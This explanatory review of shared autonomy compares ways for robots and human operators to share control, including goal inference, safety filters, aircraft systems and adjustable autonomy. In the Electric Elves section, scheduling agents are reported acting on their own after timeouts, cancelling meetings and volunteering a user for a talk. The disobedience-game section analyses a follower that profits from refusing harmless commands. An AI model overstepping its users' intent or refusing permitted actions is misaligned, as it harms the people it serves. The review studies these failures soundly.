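The assistant was much better at preventing crashes than at producing good landings. It was not given the landing site's location, so it depended on the pilot for that information. What it learned also depended on the pilot it trained with, so an assistant trained on one kind of error may be useless against another. In another test, the pilot that ignored gravity landed 46% of the time with software it had trained with, but never with software trained with the laggy pilot.

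Twelve people then played 30 rounds alone and 30 with assistance, at a tolerance of 0.6. All twelve landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less with the assistant. The pairs landed more often than the software flying alone, but also crashed more often. Players found the assistant somewhat inconsistent and thought it slowed the descent too much.

In a further test, four people had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects. They did much better with assistance than alone. However, the tolerance was 1 while a person was pressing a key and 0 otherwise, so the software never altered an actual input. People turned the drone towards the object and then let the software fly it to the pad. The test therefore provides no evidence about correcting wrong inputs on a real robot.

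### Limiting the number of interventions

The tolerance does not tell an operator how often the software will step in. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) describes an assistant that makes the smallest change to the operator's action that keeps the expected reward above a set level. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, turn this around and seek the highest reward for a limited number of interventions. They tried three ways of setting the limit:

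- a budget, meaning a fixed number of interventions per round, after which the software must obey
- a fixed penalty, λ, which the software pays for each intervention during training
- a penalty that adjusts itself towards a target rate of intervention

The third method changes λ at every step by

λ ← λ − η × (c − I),

where c is the target rate, η sets the size of the change, and I is 1 if the software intervened and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10%, λ rises by 0.9η after an intervention and falls by 0.1η after a step without one. The two balance when the software intervenes in one step out of ten.

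In tests with simulated pilots, the fixed penalty usually gave the best results for a given rate of intervention, and it outperformed the tolerance rule. In the game *Super Mario Bros.*, it came close to the best possible score while overruling a noisy player in 21% of steps. But the right penalty depends on the scale of the rewards, which an ordinary user would not know. The adjustable penalty is easier to set, but the software still intervened often when the target rate was very low, because any intervention whose gain exceeds the penalty is still worthwhile. Only the budget strictly limits the number of interventions, but it worked very badly with the laggy pilot, whose rounds lasted longer and used it up. On a real vehicle, the budget could run out just before the vehicle reaches a ledge.

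Tan and colleagues treat fewer interventions as a sign of a better experience, but they did not test this on people. The feeding study suggests that timing matters too, because some participants were frustrated that they had to do the difficult part without help and blending then helped with a part they could manage themselves.

### Assistants from 2026

Some newer assistants take their skills from large pretrained models. *SAPS* (2026) blends joystick input with the output of a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Fourteen people used it in simulation and thirteen of them on a real robot. They succeeded significantly more often than the model did alone, and on the real robot they also did better than with direct teleoperation. They had to steer for less than half the time.

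Another design learns a correction to add to the operator's action. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), the assistant holds the robot's hand steady above a peg and lets the operator decide when to grasp. It still performed well on assembly tasks with slow or noisy simulated pilots, including pilots unlike those it had trained with. That is a better result than the *Lunar Lander* assistant's in 2018, although the tasks are different.

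*BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the commands of a robot learning a task with those of an operator correcting it. The operator's share of control grows when the two sets of commands differ, when the robot's uncertainty is high, or when the operator pushes the joystick hard. This makes it easy to take over, but it also gives a hard push in the wrong direction more control than a gentle one.

### Confident help towards the wrong goal

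In the doorway example, suppose the operator wanted to go through a gap in the wall, 30 degrees to the right of the doorway. Every input was then correct, but after five of them the software gave the doorway a 97.5% probability and had taken almost complete control. The gap was not on its list of possible goals, and the inputs fit the doorway better than the ramp. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) points out that one goal can look much more likely than the others even though none is right.

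*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a user trying to open a drawer with a robot arm. The only goals the robot could recognise were a notepad and a roll of tape. At first it moved the right way, because the notepad and the drawer were both in front of it. Then it pulled towards the notepad while the user pushed towards the drawer, and neither could make progress.

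Even when the robot's list of possible goals is complete, the operator may be unable to correct its motion. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) simulated users who set off towards the wrong coffee cup and then changed their minds. The software had learned to use the joystick first to choose a cup and then, as it became more confident, only to adjust how the robot reached it. Users who changed their minds late could no longer steer to the other cup. In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, the robot sometimes had the right piece of food but the wrong position for it, and kept moving the fork back as the participant tried to correct it.

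Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *Situational Confidence Assistance* measures how well the inputs fit the most likely goal in absolute terms and makes the robot yield if the fit is poor. Bobu and colleagues' test for missing preferences works on a similar principle.
- *Learning to Share Autonomy* lets the robot learn new goals from repeated use. The user has to lead it to the drawer at first, and it helps once it recognises the task.
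- *Learned Latent Actions* changes the training so that the joystick can still change the goal when the robot is confident. In simulation, this freed the users who had changed their minds.

Fu and colleagues address the list itself. A language model receives a description of the scene and a record of completed and rejected goals, and proposes what the operator might want next. The software requests many proposals and groups those that mean the same thing. It stops when

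1 − (number of goals proposed only once) / (number of proposals)

reaches 0.95, for example when 40 proposals include only two goals that came up once. It then drops those rare goals. No goal's probability can exceed 95%, and the robot helps only when one exceeds 80%. Even then its share is just 0.1. In the doorway example, this would move the vehicle's course by only 3 degrees, from 30 to 27.

If the operator's input points more than 90 degrees away from the robot's action for every goal, the robot stops helping and the language model looks for new goals. This test would not detect that the operator is steering for the gap in the wall, which is only 30 degrees from the doorway, so the robot's small share of control protects the operator better in that case.

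Twelve people compared this system with *SAPS*, direct teleoperation and CASPER, which infers a task and then carries it out by itself. Eleven preferred the new system. On unfamiliar tasks, it succeeded 100% of the time by the third attempt, compared with about 67% for *SAPS*. Eight people ranked *SAPS* last, and some said it resisted their inputs. The new system was about as fast and successful as direct teleoperation, but people spent less time steering. The new system's developers ran this comparison, and the earlier study of *SAPS* was more favourable to it.

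None of these methods checks whether the operator's goal is a good one. Goal inference can smooth out a slip, but it also makes a mistaken goal easier to achieve. If an operator reaches steadily for the wrong medicine bottle, the robot infers that they want it and helps them get it sooner.

Yielding to inputs that fit no known goal carries a different risk, because an operator who has not seen a ledge may also give such inputs, and a robot that yields will let the vehicle drive over it.

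## The view that only dangerous commands should be blocked

A vehicle that blocks only dangerous commands would not drive forward at the ledge, but it would still turn, reverse or wait as ordered. Its software needs only a description of unacceptable outcomes, such as a fall, and a way to predict which commands lead to them. It does not have to work out whether the operator is heading for the doorway, the ramp or the gap in the wall.

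Blocking only dangerous commands avoids much of the trouble with inferring goals, because the robot doesn't need a list of possible goals that might omit the operator's. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) adds that a separate safety mechanism is generally easier to verify than the main controller, because engineers can check it without considering what the main controller is trying to achieve. This helps most when the main controller is a person, since engineers cannot verify a person's behavior.

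The price is that a veto does nothing about errors outside its description of harm, such as reaching for the wrong medicine bottle.

### How a safety filter works

Engineers usually build a veto as a safety filter, which is software between the operator's controls and the motors. Many times a second, the filter goes through three steps:

1. It predicts where the operator's command would take the robot.
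2. It checks whether the robot would still be in the safe set, the set of situations from which it can go on avoiding harm.
3. If so, it passes the command on unchanged. If not, it makes the smallest change that keeps the robot in the safe set.

The safe set excludes some situations in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and traveling toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time.

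For the tracked vehicle, the safe set follows from its brakes. At the earlier braking rate of 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs v² metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. With the ledge d metres ahead, its margin is

h = d − v²,

and it is in the safe set as long as h is at least zero. A simple filter leaves the operator alone until h reaches zero and then brakes as hard as possible.

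A gentler filter uses a control barrier function, a measure of safety that must not fall too fast. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition, which in its simplest form is

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h.

The designers choose α, which sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. At α = 1 per second, a vehicle with a margin of 0.6 metres may reduce it by no more than 0.6 metres per second. The permitted rate falls as the margin shrinks.

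The vehicle loses margin in two ways. It gets closer to the ledge at speed v, and if it accelerates at a, its stopping distance grows at 2va. The condition is therefore −v − 2va ≥ −αh, which limits the acceleration to

a ≤ 0.5 × (αh/v − 1).

Suppose the vehicle is moving at 0.6 metres per second, α is 1, and the operator demands an acceleration of 0.5.

| Distance to the ledge | Margin, h | Highest acceleration allowed | What the vehicle does |
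|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.64 m | 0.87 | Accelerates at 0.5, as ordered |
| 1.20 m | 0.84 m | 0.20 | Accelerates at 0.2 |
| 0.96 m | 0.60 m | 0 | Keeps its speed |
| 0.60 m | 0.24 m | −0.30 | Brakes gently |
| 0.36 m | 0 | −0.50 | Brakes fully and stops at the edge |

A larger α delays the intervention. At α = 4, the vehicle could still accelerate at 0.3 when it was 0.6 metres from the ledge, and it would have to brake harder later.

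Ames and colleagues show that, under some technical assumptions, a robot that starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition never leaves the set. If a disturbance pushes the robot out, obeying the condition also brings it back. In their example of following distance, the margin is the gap to the car ahead minus a minimum time gap multiplied by speed. If another driver cuts in 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, and the minimum is 2 seconds, the margin is 30 − 40 = −10 metres. At α = 0.2, the margin must then grow by at least 2 metres per second. If both cars were moving at the same speed, the car behind therefore brakes at 1 metre per second squared.

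Few machines have a safe set as simple as the vehicle's. Where there is no formula for the set, the software can simulate an emergency manoeuvre from the robot's current position and check that it ends safely. It can also learn the set by trial and error, but then the safety guarantee is only as reliable as the learned set.

### Tests with people

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, which used a car-racing simulator. The team trained a network for more than three weeks to estimate how close a car would come to leaving the track or hitting another car. They compared two filters built on this estimate. One took over completely at the last moment, while the other made the smallest change to the driver's command that satisfied a barrier condition. Of the 83 participants, 29 drove with each filter and 25 drove without one.

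Drivers with the smallest-change filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than unassisted drivers, although the difference in collisions alone was not significant. This filter intervened for 30.3% of the driving time, against 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but its average change to the driver's input was about 40% smaller. Its users felt significantly more in control than users of the last-moment filter, and not significantly less in control than unassisted drivers. Frequent small corrections therefore seem to disturb people less than larger, rarer ones. Oh and colleagues warn that drivers may come to rely on the filter and fail to develop their own skill.

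A filter can also work by scaling the operator's command. In *Variable-Scaling Rate Control for Collision-Free Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, Zhang and Khurshid (2019) multiplied a simulated drone's commanded speed by 1 minus the risk of collision, so that a command certain to cause a crash produced no movement. Fifteen people flew the drone through narrow corridors without a collision under all three versions of this rule. The simplest version made them significantly slower, because a wall beside the drone slowed it even when it was flying along the corridor. A version that considered only obstacles in the direction of travel did not slow them significantly. But with this version about half the participants overshot a target just outside the corridor, compared with three when the software did not adjust speed for collision risk, because the same joystick position suddenly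 produced a much higher speed once the walls were behind the drone.

Results for other robots are more mixed. In a robot-arm study, *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a barrier filter without goal assistance led to the fewest collisions, but participants were split between preferring no assistance and preferring the filter combined with goal assistance. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) tested barrier-based assistance on a legged robot and found that it reduced operators' effort. The robot's closest approach to the centre of an obstacle was 0.25 metres with assistance and 0.16 metres without, but the study found no statistically significant gain in safety. A filter may have few collisions to prevent when operators are already careful.

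### Written specifications

A barrier describes a boundary in space or speed. Some requirements concern the order of events, such as "do not crash before reaching the exit". Engineers can write these in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues compute assistance from such a specification in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019). In their main example, a simulated wheelchair had to have at least a 0.7 probability of reaching a target without hitting a randomly moving vacuum cleaner.

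They first recorded people's commands and estimated each person's strategy, meaning the probability of each command in each situation. One participant's strategy met the requirement with a probability of only 0.546. The software then looked for a repaired strategy that reached 0.7 while minimising

the largest value of |repaired probability − operator's probability|

over all situations and commands. It did this by setting a limit on the change, testing whether any strategy within the limit would succeed, and raising or lowering the limit accordingly. The answer was 0.03. A command that the operator gave 40% of the time in some situation would therefore occur between 37% and 43% of the time after the repair. An earlier method needed changes of up to 0.15.

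Stricter specifications require much larger changes to the operator's strategy. In a simulated drone patrol, the largest change was 0.054 when the required probability was 0.7 and the drone had an expected 80 time steps to reach the next region. It rose to 0.598 when the required probability was 0.9 and the drone had an expected 20 steps, so in some situations the drone hardly followed the operator's strategy.

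This method loses some of a veto's appeal. Its specification names the target, so the designers have to know the goal. It also depends on a model of the operator and assumes that people steer the same way once they have assistance, which Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They would need 1,060 demonstrations to be 99% sure that the estimated probability of success was within 0.05 of the true one. The guarantee covers probabilities over a whole journey, so a particular dangerous command may still get through.

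### Making dangerous movements harder

Some harms are hard to specify. When two robot arms open a box or scoop rice with a spoon, a small misalignment can ruin the attempt several seconds later. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained software on recordings of successful and failed attempts. The software scores each command by how likely the task is to stay on course, and is designed to score unfamiliar commands low.

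The operator holds a pair of lightweight arms whose movements the robot's arms copy. When the score falls, motors in the operator's arms resist the risky movement and nudge the hand in a safer direction. The operator can still overcome the resistance, so this is weaker than a veto, but the warning comes while there is time to correct the movement.

Operators succeeded in 394 of 400 attempts, 40 at each of ten household tasks, compared with 360 using the best rival remote-control system. They were also faster, taking 157 seconds to fold a towel, compared with 198 using the rival system. People using their own hands took 22 seconds. The systems differed in more than failure prediction, so the comparison does not show how much failure prediction helped. Zhou and colleagues expect the scores to become less reliable when the robot's hands or the materials change. The suggested movements can also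 conflict with the way objects are touching.

### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

A guide dog can veto a command to step into traffic, but its handler still decides where to go. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) modeled this relationship as a game between a leader, who proposes actions, and a follower, who obeys or disobeys. The roles are reversed from the off-switch game, in which the human could stop an action the robot proposed.

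Each action leads straight to the goal, harms the leader, or does neither. The leader can recognise actions that reach the goal but cannot tell harmful actions from the rest. The follower can distinguish all three kinds. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes again. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm.

| Proposed action | Follower obeys (leader's payoff, follower's payoff) | Follower disobeys (leader's payoff, follower's payoff) |
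|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | +1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Harms the leader | −1, −1 | 0, +1 |
| Does neither | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

In a single round, the follower does best by disobeying harmful proposals and obeying everything else. A leader who expects this can safely propose any action that reaches the goal. If there is none, the leader can try other actions and rely on the follower to stop the harmful ones. The follower gets no reward for reaching the goal, so it can focus on safety without knowing where the leader wants to go, which supports the main argument for a veto.

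Longer games can contain a safety trap, a group of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the group. Suppose the door of a room jams behind the tracked vehicle, and the only other way out is over a ledge. The operator can drive around the room or order the vehicle over the ledge, but the vehicle will always block the second order, so it stays undamaged and never reaches the person it was sent to find.

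The follower earns a point for each harmful command it refuses, so it gains from a trap. Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can counter this by persistently proposing actions that reach the goal, because the follower loses a point each time it refuses one. They conclude that optimal play reaches the goal whenever a safe path to it exists.

The payoffs cast some doubt on that conclusion. Suppose the leader is one step from a position where the goal is within reach, and has three actions that look alike. One is the step forward and two are harmful. A leader who picks at random proposes a harmful action two times in three, so a follower that refuses everything earns an average of one third of a point per turn for as long as the game continues. If it obeyed the harmless proposal, it would stop earning those points. Designers could remove this incentive by giving no points for justified refusals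 while still penalising harm and needless refusals.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines a related problem in continuous motion, where a filter can create unwanted resting points and endless loops. For example, a robot heading straight for a target behind a round pillar may stop at the pillar, because stopping is the smallest change that makes the "forward" command safe. An operator who sees the pillar can steer around it, but one who doesn't may think the robot has broken down.

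Hornig and Mirsky assume that the follower recognises harm perfectly and that the surroundings do not change. They note that real AI systems make errors, which makes a safety trap especially dangerous. If a follower misses 1% of harmful commands and a frustrated leader proposes 100 of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

### Fighter aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 within ten seconds. His instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, who worked for the US Air Force, and colleagues describe the case and the system's design.

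Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path would come within a safety buffer of the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and hands back control once the aircraft is clear. A system that questioned the pilot or waited for a command to reject would not have helped in Arizona.

Preventing collisions was the design's third priority, after doing no harm and not interfering. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a lower level of protection for low flying or switch the system off. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a part it depends on has failed.

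To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They derived a rule that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, or about 300 metres of flight at 400 knots. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98% reliable. A dramatic rescue shows a veto working in a case where the operator could do nothing, but it does not show how often the system fails or acts needlessly.

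### Cars and the wrong pedal

Drivers who mean to brake sometimes press the accelerator. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has estimated that pedal errors cause about 16,000 preventable crashes a year in the United States. To prevent these crashes, some cars now cut engine power or brake when a driver floors the accelerator with an obstacle close ahead.

UN Regulation No. 175, which came into force in June 2025, sets a common standard for these systems. In its original version, the test starts with a stationary car 1 metre or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the accelerator fully pressed. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 kilometres per hour and at least 30% slower than it would have without the system. A car that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared would reach about 10.8 kilometres per hour over 1.5 metres. A 30% reduction would bring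 that down to 7.6, so the car would pass despite hitting the obstacle. Japan will require such systems on new domestic models of passenger car with automatic transmission from September 2028.

Parking is a nearly ideal case for a veto. The obstacle is near and easy to detect, hardly anyone accelerates hard towards a wall on purpose, and a stationary car usually endangers nobody. However, the regulation is a performance test and does not show how many crashes the systems prevent.

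### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft automation can also cause a crash by acting on a false sensor reading. The 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The original version relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

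Supporters of a veto can say that MCAS was not one, because it issued its own commands instead of only blocking the pilots'. That is true, but the distinction matters little for aircraft. An aircraft cannot stop to avoid danger as a car can, so Auto GCAS also moves the controls itself. The two systems differ more in how their designers prepared for faults. Auto GCAS checks the equipment it depends on and stays inactive if some of it has failed, and the pilot can interrupt it. The US Federal Aviation Administration required similar protections before it allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show that the nose is too high, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

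### When the limit is wrong

A safe set depends on its designers' assumptions. In the braking example, the vehicle needs 0.36 metres to stop from 0.6 metres per second. If the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only half the expected deceleration, it needs 0.72 metres, and a filter that brakes only at the last moment will let it go over the edge. Designers can plan for a wet floor, but this lowers the permitted speed at 1 metre from the ledge to 0.71 metres per second, down from 1, even when the floor is dry. Several such precautions together can make a robot too slow to be useful.

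A filter can also block safe commands by mistake. Zhang and Khurshid point out that a drone's sensors may register free space as occupied, so operators may need a way to override the filter. Their drone could in theory also get stuck beside an obstacle, with its commanded speed scaled to zero in every direction.

Stopping can be dangerous too. A vehicle that stops at a ledge while the ceiling is collapsing would be safer driving over it. Similarly, a driver trapped between the lowered barriers of a level crossing as a train approaches should accelerate into the barrier, but a system designed to catch pedal errors may treat that command as a slip. A filter could allow this if its designers had listed the train as a hazard and given it priority over the barrier, but they cannot list every emergency.

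The usual answer is to let the operator override the veto by a deliberate act, as Auto GCAS does with its off switch. Putting the override on a separate control protects well against slips, because an operator is unlikely to press both controls by accident. But as with the SuperScout robots, an operator who has not seen the ledge may override the stop by mistake, so the robot should at least show why it has stopped. Some robots go further and explain their refusals in speech.

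An override is also harder to justify when it could harm other people. An operator may reasonably sacrifice a vehicle to save time, but not someone standing below the ledge. The EU's Machinery Regulation similarly requires an autonomous mobile machine's safety functions to stay active regardless of the remote supervisor's orders. A designer could therefore let the operator override the stop only when the space below is empty, but the vehicle's sensors may be unable to see over the edge until the vehicle is too close.

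## Giving control to whoever is more reliable

When the software stops the vehicle at a ledge but the operator insists on going forward, a robot's veto or an operator's override settles the disagreement regardless of which of them has better information. Advocates of adjustable autonomy would instead give each decision to whichever is likely to make it better.

Systems that give control to whoever is more reliable also have to allow for delay, because even an operator who always decides correctly is little help if the answer comes too late.

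### Asking, waiting and acting

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, turned this trade-off into a calculation. Earlier systems, they observed, made a single choice between acting and asking. Some asked whenever they were uncertain and others whenever an error could do serious harm, but none had a plan for an operator who didn't answer. Scerri and colleagues compare whole strategies, such as "ask for five minutes, then decide", using four quantities:

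- the expected quality of each party's decision, which reflects how often it is wrong and how much its errors cost
- the probability that each party replies by a given time
- the cost of waiting, which normally rises until some deadline
- the price of postponing the deadline, and the time this gains

The expected value of asking until time T and then deciding is

Σ P(reply at t) × (operator's quality − cost of waiting until t) + P(no reply by T) × (robot's quality − cost of waiting until T),

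where the sum covers all times up to T.

Suppose a right decision is worth +1 and a wrong one −10. A robot that is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 if it decides at once. The operator replies in time with probability 0.6, and waiting costs 0.5 if there is a reply and 1 if there is none. If the operator is right 95% of the time, their decision is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and asking first scores

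0.6 × (0.45 − 0.5) + 0.4 × (−1.2 − 1) = −0.91.

That is better than −1.2. But if the operator is right 85% of the time, asking first scores −1.57, which is worse than acting alone, even though the operator is still the better judge. With these penalties for waiting, asking first is better only if the operator is right more than about 91% of the time. Even an operator who is right 95% of the time is worth asking only if the chance of a reply is above 47%.

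The robot may also be able to gain time for a reply. Suppose the vehicle is waiting beside a leaning wall and can back away for a penalty of 0.2, after which waiting adds no further penalty. If the first request gets no reply, it backs away and asks once more, with the same chance of an answer.

| Strategy | Operator right 95% of the time | Operator right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | −1.20 | −1.20 |
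| Ask, then decide | −0.91 | −1.57 |
| Ask, back away, ask again, then decide | −0.59 | −1.52 |

Scerri and colleagues show that postponing is most useful when a reply is neither very unlikely nor almost certain. If the operator is unlikely to answer, the extra time is wasted, and if an answer is about to arrive, postponing helps little because the wait is almost over.

The robot should take the decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the expected gain from the operator's better judgment. In the example, that gain is 1.65 when the operator is right 95% of the time and 0.55 when they are right 85% of the time. No strategy is best in every situation. Scerri and colleagues generated random problems with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, and the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of them.

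The accuracy figures are the weak point. Whether the robot should ask at all depends here on whether the operator errs 5% or 15% of the time. Twenty observed decisions are too few to distinguish those rates reliably, since they would contain on average one error at 5% and three at 15%.

### The Electric Elves

The model came out of a failure in Electric Elves, a system that Scerri and colleagues ran at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each researcher had a software agent named Friday that rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch. Like a robot with adjustable autonomy, each agent had to choose between acting and asking someone who might not answer. Users took about five minutes to reply at their desks, about an hour through a handheld device, and around two days when asked whether they would give a talk.

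In an early version, each Friday learned from examples what to do and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own. Several things then went wrong:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another ran out of time and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
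- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give, again after a time limit expired.

The agents made these errors; none of the users had given a wrong command. A time limit prevents an unresponsive person from holding up a decision, but it leaves that decision to a machine that may have asked for input because it was likely to get the answer wrong.

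The replacement planned its strategies with a Markov decision process, a method for choosing sequences of actions when their results are uncertain. It heavily penalized wrongly cancelling a meeting and effectively ruled out a fourth delay. For a small meeting with the user in the office, Scerri and colleagues calculated a value of 14.8 for deciding alone, 41.9 for asking and then deciding, and −277 for waiting as long as the user took to answer. For a large meeting with the user out of the department, asking first had no higher value than deciding alone.

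Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. When meetings were delayed, the Fridays usually made at least half of those decisions on their own, and they never repeated the earlier disasters. These results are encouraging, but the developers were among the users and there was no comparison group. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case their Friday decided they were late.

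The model can account for people who decide badly, but the version that managed meetings assumed that any answer from a user was correct, so the deployment is weak evidence about operator error.

Further tests showed that Friday asked most often when changing a meeting carried a moderate penalty. When the penalty was small, it could risk an error. When the penalty was very large, it could safely leave the meeting alone, so high stakes alone are not a reason to ask.

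### Sliding autonomy in robot teams

Robots that work in teams need to ask for help because one person cannot watch them all. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) describes three robots that built a square frame from four beams and four corner pieces. One robot braced the corners, another inserted the beams, and the third supplied camera images. Without human help, they averaged 7.3 minutes per side and succeeded with 75% of the sides. If each side fails independently, they would finish a whole square 32% of the time.

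"Sliding autonomy" is another name for adjustable autonomy, and Sellner and colleagues prefer it because control moves back and forth during the work. Their software records how long the robots and each individual operator take over a task and how often they fail. Before each attempt, it compares the expected time for either party to go next. For the robots this is

P(success) × time if they succeed + P(failure) × (time if they fail + expected time to finish afterwards).

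Suppose the robots need 7 minutes when they succeed and lose 10 when they fail, while an operator always succeeds in 12. With a 75% chance of success, letting the robots try first takes 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × (10 + 12) = 10.75 minutes on average, which is less than 12, so they should try. One failure makes another more likely. If the chance of success drops to 40% after the first failure, letting the robots try again would take another 16 minutes on average, so the software should call the operator.

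The software predicts a beginner's performance on the next attempt from a learning curve, which usually levels off after 15 to 20 attempts at a task. It also limits how long the operator can keep control, because people rarely hand it back voluntarily.

A person and a robot can split control of a task. Sellner and colleagues divide most tasks into doing the work and monitoring it. The robots are good at pushing a beam into a corner piece, but the final gap is about the size of the error in their camera measurements, so a person may judge better whether the beam is in. When the camera robot loses sight of a marker, the roles reverse, because a person knows where to look but the software is better at noticing when the marker comes into view.

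The experiment compared full autonomy, teleoperation and two forms of sliding autonomy. In one form, the operator could step in only when the robots requested help, and in the other, the operator could step in at any time. The autonomous team was faster than teleoperation but less reliable. Both sliding forms were nearly as fast as full autonomy, made the team more reliable, and were less work for the operator than teleoperation. Operators' preferences between the two forms depended on the person and the task.

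These results apply to jobs in which a failed attempt wastes a few minutes. A rule that minimises expected time would be a poor choice at a ledge, where a failure can end the mission and it is worth waiting for a slow, careful operator.

Records of past performance can also go out of date when conditions change. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a robot that checks whether its observations still match its predictions. It adds up the predicted probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one it observes. Suppose it expects to move normally with probability 80%, slowly with 15% and not at all with 5%. If it moves slowly, the sum is 5%. If the sum is below a set threshold, the robot simulates the rest of its task again and reports its confidence to the supervisor, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". The supervisor then decides whether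 to take over. The check responded to unexpected observations in simulated and real navigation, but if the sensors missed a ledge, it would not respond until the robot tipped over it.

### When either side can take over

In a mixed-initiative system, both the operator and the software can change who is driving. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, tested one on a wheeled robot that could drive itself or follow a joystick. The software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would recommend, and kept a running average of the shortfall:

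new average = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × previous average.

An average shortfall of about 0.07 metres per second counted as large. Chiou and colleagues chose these numbers to match when earlier operators had switched. Since the shortfall could not exceed 0.1 metres per second, the average would take 20 updates to reach 0.07 after the robot stopped. At that threshold, the software passed control to the other party, unless the robot was reversing, because a driver who reverses may be freeing it from a tight spot.

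This rule detects when the current driver is doing badly and assumes the other would do better. The simulated test was arranged so that this assumption was usually true. In one part of the course, operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects while driving, and in another, the robot's laser scanner became unreliable.

| Test | Who could switch | Average time | Switches per run | Made by software |
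|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 16 people | Operator | 418.5 s | 10.4 | None |
| Simulation, 16 people | Software | 392.3 s | 3.1 | All |
| Simulation, 16 people | Either | 374.2 s | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Nobody (joystick only) | 366.3 s | None | None |
| Real robot, 12 people | Operator | 327.9 s | 9.1 | None |
| Real robot, 12 people | Either | 349.5 s | 15.1 | 3.4 |

The mixed system was significantly faster than the others in the simulation, but practice may explain part of the gain, because the same people had done the operator-only runs on the same course seven months earlier. The software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches. Knowing that it would step in may have helped participants more than its switches did, since several said they trusted it to keep the robot moving while they worked on the pictures.

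The test with a real robot is the better comparison because it rotated the order of the conditions. Participants drove through a university building, looking for hazard signs and for toy animals that stood for victims. They were significantly faster when they alone could switch modes than when they had only the joystick. The mixed system was not significantly different from either.

Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a "conflict for control". Some participants drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software registered a lack of progress towards the goal, a measure that could not distinguish a sensible detour from an operator error, and took over. The participants then took control back. The switch counts are consistent with this explanation. The mixed system had six more switches per run than the operator-only one, about what 3.4 takeovers by the software would add if participants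 reversed most of them. Runs with more takeovers were also slower, but the software may equally have stepped in more often for people who were struggling.

### Novices and experts

Some operators are more reliable than others. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, January 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some experience with robots or AI, and five were experienced. Everyone watched the same recorded runs on four maps and could intervene once per map by placing a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

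Novices intervened significantly earlier than more experienced people, who gave the robot time to recover by itself. Novices often stepped in as soon as it stopped or came near a wall. The robot explored significantly more ground after interventions by the more experienced people than it did alone, but novices' interventions made no significant difference. On one map, the robot did better without any human help.

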